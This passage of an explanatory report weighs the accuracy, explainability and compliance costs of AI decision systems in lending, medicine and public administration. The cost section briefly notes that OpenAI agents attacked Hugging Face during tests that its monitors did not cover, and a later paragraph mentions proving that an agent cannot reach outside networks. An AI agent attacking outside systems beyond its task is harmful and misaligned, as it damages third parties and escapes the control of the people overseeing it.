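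Wrong advice can mislead doctors too. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all had 20 hours of training in using AI. One group could consult correct answers from a language model, while the other group's answers contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. The group whose answers contained errors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the other group.

OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, tested a language model during visits with real patients. The model checked clinicians' notes and flagged possible mistakes. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the nearly 40,000 visits and found that clinicians with the model made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI was studying its own product, but the arrangement is promising because the clinician forms an opinion before the model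 checks it.

These trials used models much weaker than those available in late 2026. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but doctors may find the remaining ones harder to spot. None of the trials compared the same advice with and without reasons, so they provide little evidence on whether explanations helped.

### Three purposes of an explanation

Nearly all of these experiments test whether an explanation helps users catch a system's errors. Explanations can also help people contest decisions that affect them, or help developers improve the system. An explanation that doesn't help users catch errors could still be good for these other purposes.

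A loan officer who sees "missed payment in March" as the reason for a refusal may accept it without question, but the applicant knows whether she missed the payment and has a strong reason to object if she didn't. The rights in the GDPR and Article 86 of the AI Act are meant for people like her, so experiments in which strangers are paid a few cents to judge hotel reviews reveal very little about those rights. To test them, a lender could randomly send refused applicants letters with different amounts of detail, all above the legal minimum, and count how many applicants found a real mistake and had it corrected. This count would be more informative than asking applicants whether they liked the letter.

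Researchers have done more to test whether explanations help developers, with mixed results. In the exercise Amodei described, some of the teams that found the hidden fault used interpretability tools. But Bansal and colleagues cite research in which explanations misled data scientists into trusting models too much when deciding whether to deploy them. The pneumonia model was a success, but one case doesn't show how often readers would miss a dangerous rule.

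### From crowd workers to officials

Many participants in these experiments were crowd workers, who are paid to do short tasks online. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, they spent about 17 seconds on each beer review and earned five cents for each correct answer. An official deciding on someone's benefits has more training and time, and ought to care more about the result. Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants, so these studies may understate how much advice helps professionals.

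But expertise doesn't always lead to better use of advice. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the almost perfect system raised less experienced recruiters' accuracy by about 17 points and experienced recruiters' accuracy by only 11. The experienced recruiters trusted their own judgement more, which was a mistake with that system.

Working conditions may also make officials worse at catching errors than the experiments suggest. The system misjudged 16% of the reviews in Bansal and colleagues' experiment and half of those in Schemmer and colleagues'. If a deployed system is wrong once in 100 cases, an official who reviews 40 files a day will see about two errors a week, and it is hard to stay alert for errors that rare. Bansal and colleagues also told participants after every answer whether it was correct. A loan officer has to wait much longer for feedback, if she gets any. She may also expect more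 blame for a mistake she makes by overruling the system than for one she makes by following it.

An agency can test how its own staff compare with crowd workers by adding files with known errors to their normal work and removing them before they affect anyone. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into baggage scans. If officials caught 180 of 300 planted errors, the agency would know that they catch about 60% of errors of that kind, give or take six percentage points. It could then show explanations for a random half of the files to see whether they change that rate.

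## Cost studies: whether more spending would secure both properties

More spending would make most AI decisions more accurate and better explained, and some of these improvements are cheap. But it would not fully secure either property, because several of the shortfalls have causes other than a lack of money.

### Why firms spend too little

More spending could have remedied many of the failures described so far. The Australian government could have collected payslips instead of averaging people's income, and OpenAI could have run its monitors on the tests from which its agents attacked Hugging Face. Firms can also test more cases, keep better records, use simpler models and buy more computing power. An optimist can reasonably say that regulators should require all of this before anyone worries about theoretical limits.

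Firms often underspend because other people bear much of the harm. Suppose a bank could buy better employment records at a cost of $1,500 for each wrongful refusal they prevented. The bank earns only $1,000 on a repaid loan, so it doesn't buy them. But each wrongly refused applicant also loses $2,000 by borrowing elsewhere at a higher rate, so spending $1,500 would have prevented a combined loss of $3,000. If the law made the bank liable for the applicant's loss, the bank would buy the records.

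*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes the same problem in criminal justice. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial program, to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of these entries, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake. These mistakes cost the company that sells the program nothing, even though one can keep someone in prison for years.

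### The accuracy an interpretable model gives up

If interpretable models are less accurate, a regulator who insists on them is paying for explanations with wrong decisions. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is unavoidable, at least for tables of meaningful facts such as age and income. Her best-known example is a model that predicts an arrest within two years if any of these rules applies:

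- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences.

On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules made both kinds of error at about the same rates as COMPAS. This is good evidence that the courts gained no accuracy from the more complicated program. It is weaker evidence that simple models are accurate, because Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in a 2018 study that COMPAS was right only about 65% of the time there.

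A 2018 credit-scoring contest is another example. The scoring company FICO required entrants to build an opaque model of credit default and then explain it. One team instead submitted an interpretable model that anyone could read. Rudin reports that the interpretable and opaque models performed equally well on FICO's data, and the team's model won a prize.

An interpretable model can even lead to better predictions. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms she tried differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped her team find mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

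### Why many good models may exist

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains why simple models so often keep up. In the loan example, the argument goes like this:

1. Repayment is partly a matter of chance, so borrowers with the same records often have different outcomes.
2. A very complex model learns these accidents as if they were patterns and does worse on new applicants. The bank's analysts notice this and choose a simpler type of model.
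3. Among models of the simpler type, a larger share perform about as well as the best one.
4. If many different models perform about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple enough to read.

Statisticians call this abundance of good models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same events.

The argument makes a good interpretable model likely but doesn't guarantee that one exists or that anyone will find it. To look for one, a computer can minimise

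share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, the computer adds a rule only when the rule corrects at least 1% of the cases. Trying every possible list of rules could take far too long to be practical, but an algorithm that safely skips most of them found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

The argument also depends on the outcome being noisy. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, points out that a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so a complex model has no noise in the outcome to learn by mistake. Very complex networks dominate work on images and language, and nobody has built a readable model that writes as well as a large language model. As a partial solution for images, Rudin describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs. These networks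 are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from. They show which parts matched, but not how the network calculated the match.

High accuracy and interpretability are hard to achieve together. Choosing an interpretable model sacrifices the least accuracy where chance plays a large part in the outcome, but irreducible error prevents any model from being very accurate there. Accuracy is highest where the input fully determines the right answer, as in recognising a chair, but the best models for such tasks are the hardest to interpret. The bank may be able to replace its opaque model with a scorecard without losing accuracy, but the scorecard will still be wrong about hundreds of applicants.

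### Students and house prices

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) measured the trade-off in two tasks that a public agency might face. One was to predict which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The other was to predict which of 21,613 houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect them. The researchers assumed that the school and the assessors could each handle a quarter of the cases, so they also measured precision among the quarter that each model ranked highest.

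| Task | Measure | Best opaque model | Best interpretable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Accuracy | 89% | 88% |
| Students | Precision in the top quarter | 77% | 77% |
| Houses | Accuracy | 89% | 88% |
| Houses | Precision in the top quarter | 85% | 78% |

In each task, the interpretable model was about one percentage point less accurate. But the assessors would visit about 5,400 houses, and nearly 400 more of those visits would be to the wrong houses if they used the interpretable model. An agency that looked only at overall accuracy would miss this difference.

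Bell and colleagues also tested whether people understood interpretable models better than opaque ones. For each task they recruited 168 people who worked in education or real estate, and asked them to predict a model's output and identify its most important factor. People did about equally well with both kinds of model, and found the interpretable ones more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree assumed that the factor at the top mattered most, even when it didn't.

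This finding suggests that staff won't necessarily understand a model just because they can see its formula, but it doesn't make the opaque models equally good for legal purposes. Participants spent about ten minutes on the whole study, whereas a refused applicant's lawyer could spend a day with a formula and work out exactly why the score was low. *No silver bullet* adds that people who read an interpretable model by hand tend to include conditions that made no difference to the decision. For decision trees, a computer can remove these conditions quickly and at little cost.

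### Newer comparisons

Larger studies mostly support Rudin on tabular data. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models, which add up a separate score for each input, with seven common machine-learning models. They found no strict trade-off in 68,500 runs on 20 datasets. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), however, describes 16 pharmaceutical tasks where opaque models were more accurate, but only by a limited amount.

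The gap is also small for one of the newest kinds of model, a large network trained in advance to handle many different tables. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) modifies such a network to classify a new case by a weighted vote of past cases. The modified network's average accuracy on 55 datasets was 82.87%, compared with 83.05% for the original network and 83.33% for a combination of several runs. Because the network still calculates the weights, the bank could tell an applicant which past borrowers counted against her, but not why the network scored them as similar to her.

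Averages can hide large losses on particular datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) reports F1 scores, averaged over the possible classes, for seven datasets. On one of them, logistic regression, a simple model, scored 0.36, while XGBoost, an opaque collection of decision trees, scored 0.97. XNNTab, a neural network designed to be interpretable, scored 0.96. It came within about 0.02 of XGBoost on six of the seven datasets and trailed by 0.06 on the other. A lender that tried only logistic regression might wrongly conclude that any interpretable model would sacrifice too much accuracy.

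*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably indicate which method would perform best. A firm therefore has to try several to find the one that works best for its data. Methods that search for especially small models also took much longer to train.

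Even after all this effort, an opaque model will sometimes remain more accurate than a readable one. *Stop comparing spells* imagines a readable model that detects 75% of imminent cardiac arrests in intensive care and an opaque one that detects 85%. Among 1,000 patients about to have an arrest, the opaque model would warn doctors about 100 more. The article argues that such gaps often exist because too little was invested in the readable model. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites an opposing argument, much like London's, that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average.

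If the extra warnings saved lives without causing many more false alarms, the opaque model would be the better choice. But the hospital can't know what it gains from that model unless somebody has seriously tried to build the readable one. Rudin proposes that firms selling an opaque model should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task. The rule is sensible because it is fairly cheap to follow and would show how much accuracy, if any, an interpretable model loses in each case. She also suggests banning opaque models for some high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well.

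### What compliance costs

The European Commission published a cost estimate with its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. It assumed that an average high-risk system costs €170,000 to develop. Meeting the requirements would cost the provider €6,000 to €7,000, and verifying this would cost another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5% to 9% of the development cost. Organisations that used the system would also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

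In a supporting study with two consultancies, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a research institute in Brussels, estimated a higher cost of €29,277, or 17% of the development cost, for a firm that would otherwise do none of the required work. The Commission assumed that firms would do much of this work even without a law. The largest item in the CEPS estimate was €10,733 for accuracy and robustness. CEPS also estimated that a firm with no quality management system would have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up.

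The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, used the CEPS figures to predict that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and could cost a small firm €400,000. The CEPS researchers objected that most of the requirements apply only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5–15% of AI applications, and that many firms already have a quality management system. Their objection to the total is fair, but a start-up that sells one hiring tool and has no quality management system could still face a cost close to €400,000.

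All these numbers are forecasts from before any firm had complied and before the technical standards existed. They also exclude the cost of explaining individual decisions, because the right to an explanation in Article 86 was not in the 2021 proposal. Most importantly, they cover the cost of testing and documenting a system, and that work does not ensure any particular level of accuracy.

The effect of spending more depends on the task. If a person who earns €30 an hour takes two minutes to check a case, each check costs €1. A provider that spent the whole €10,733 on checking a payslip reader, and found no mistakes, could be 95% confident that it misreads fewer than about three payslips in 10,000. To lower that limit to three in 100,000, the provider would have to spend ten times as much. If the model predicts loan defaults, the provider can't use the same money to check its predictions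 until the borrowers have had time to repay.

Besides costing money, explanations can conflict with privacy and fraud prevention. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* gives the example of automatic border gates, which generally should not keep personal data. Without a record, nobody can tell a traveller why the gate rejected her. A bank that explains how it detects fraud also helps fraudsters avoid detection. Spending more on records or explanations would make these conflicts worse.

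### What more computing buys

A firm with money to spend on computing can run a model several times on each question and take the majority answer. Suppose that a model answers yes-or-no questions and is wrong 10% of the time. If its errors are independent, a majority of five runs is wrong only when at least three runs are wrong:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

Errors are rarely independent, though, because each run uses the same model and the same information. Suppose the model always gets 4% of the questions wrong. Repetition can reduce only the other six percentage points of error, which come from the remaining 96% of questions, where each run has a 6.25% chance of being wrong.

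| Runs per question | Error if all mistakes are independent | Error if the model always gets 4% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 4.2% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 4.01% |

If each run costs two cents and the firm has a million questions, going from one run to three costs $40,000 and prevents about 49,000 errors, or roughly 80 cents per error prevented. Going from three to five prevents about 8,700 more, at nearly $5 each, and going from five to nine prevents about 2,000 more, at around $39 each. Any number of further runs would prevent at most another 100 or so, and the error rate would never fall below 4%.

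Real models seem to repeat their mistakes. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues in which models answered each question twice, a single answer from Gemini 3 Pro was wrong about 28% of the time. If its errors were independent, both answers would be wrong on about 8% of the questions, and the two wrong answers would match on even fewer. Gemini 3 Pro gave matching wrong answers on about 9%.

A firm can make errors less alike by using different models or giving them new sources of information, such as a search engine or an applicant's verified employment record. Extra runs on the same file can't reveal that a borrower will fall ill next year.

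### What a proof costs

The best-documented figures on the effort needed for a full proof of software come from seL4, a kernel, which is the core program of an operating system. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia announced a computer-checked proof that the kernel's code behaves as its formal specification requires. Designing and writing the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of code took a little over two person-years. Proving it correct took about 20, including nine spent on methods and tools that other projects could reuse. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of code.

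The developers later put the cost of building and verifying seL4 at just under $400 a line, or a little over $3 million in total. They compared this with about $1,000 a line for conventional high-security certification, which provides no such proof. The proof also revealed 144 defects in code where earlier testing and use had found 16. For a small program on which lives depend, this seems worth the cost. At the same rate, a system as large as Linux, with more than 30 million lines, would cost over $10 billion. The actual figure would probably be higher because the parts of such a system interact in so many ways.

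The seL4 proof assumed, among other things, that the hardware works correctly. But the kernel's developers could state what every function was supposed to do, and they wrote the code to make the proof easier. Nobody chooses the parameters of a neural network one by one or knows what any of them ought to be. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* reports that writing a complete set of requirements is considered the hardest part of certifying a neural network by traditional methods.

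The program that runs a trained language model can be short. At seL4's cost per line, engineers could verify 2,000 lines of such code for less than $800,000. They would then have a proof that the computer multiplies and adds the model's parameters correctly, but no evidence that the model's answers are true. AI tools may make proofs much cheaper to write, but each proof would still need a specification.

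### Which shortfalls money can remove

The different kinds of shortfall respond to money very differently:

| Shortfall | Effect of more money | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missing records, tests or monitoring | Removes it | Staff can do the work |
| An opaque model where a readable one is as accurate | Removes it | The firm can find and use the readable one |
| Wrong answers that a program can detect | Removes them | The system can withhold them |
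| Uncertainty about an error rate | Reduces it, with diminishing returns | A bound ten times lower needs ten times as many checks |
| Errors that vary between runs | Reduces them, with diminishing returns | Each extra run prevents fewer |
| Parts of a large network that nobody understands | Reduces them, with diminishing returns | Researchers can't show that they have found everything important |
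| Outcomes that depend on later events | Cannot touch it | The information doesn't exist yet |
| Disagreement about which errors matter most | Cannot touch it | It is a judgement about whose losses count |

A shortfall can move from one group to another. Better verification methods might make a proof that is now impractical affordable for a firm. New information can also make some outcomes more predictable, as verified employment records did for the bank. Distribution shift is hard to assign to one group, because a bank can pay to detect a recession's effects sooner but can't test its model on a recession that hasn't happened.

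Shortfalls that money can remove can be serious, as Robodebt shows. Regulators could therefore be right to start with them, even if no amount of spending would secure both accuracy and explainability.

### Whether anyone needs a guarantee

Optimists can fairly reply to these limits that nobody guarantees people's decisions either. Buijsman compares the view that accuracy is enough with John Rawls's account of criminal trials, in which a procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. By that standard, a model that makes fewer mistakes than loan officers is good enough to replace them, and waiting for a proof would mean more mistakes in the meantime. Radiologists in Germany found more cancers in women when they used AI, and this benefit did not depend on a proof.

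The comparison also applies to explanations, since loan officers can give reasons that are not the real ones. If a scorecard's reasons are exact but nobody can guarantee that its predictions are right, it would be odd to reject it for that and return the decision to a loan officer, who can guarantee neither correct predictions nor accurate reasons.

Sceptics can reply that equal error rates don't mean equal harm. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of the people who would repay. If their officers make independent mistakes, a good applicant who keeps trying will almost certainly get a loan. If all ten use the same model, they refuse the same 10%. Real officers read the same files and share some prejudices, so their mistakes aren't independent, but they are probably less alike than the mistakes of ten copies of one program.

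A good average record also gives little assurance when one failure could be disastrous or when an attacker is looking for the cases that fail. A million correct decisions by an AI agent would not make up for one successful attack on a hospital's computers. For such uses, it makes sense to require proof of a narrow but important property, such as that the agent cannot reach outside networks, even if nobody can prove that its decisions are good.

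For ordinary lending, outperforming human loan officers seems a reasonable standard, provided someone has made the comparison, but making it also costs money. To find out how many of the 1,350 refused applicants would have repaid, the bank would have to lend to some of them. If it chose 100 at random, about 30 would default and 70 would repay, for a net loss of about $170,000. The bank would also need to lend to a random sample of the people its officers would refuse.
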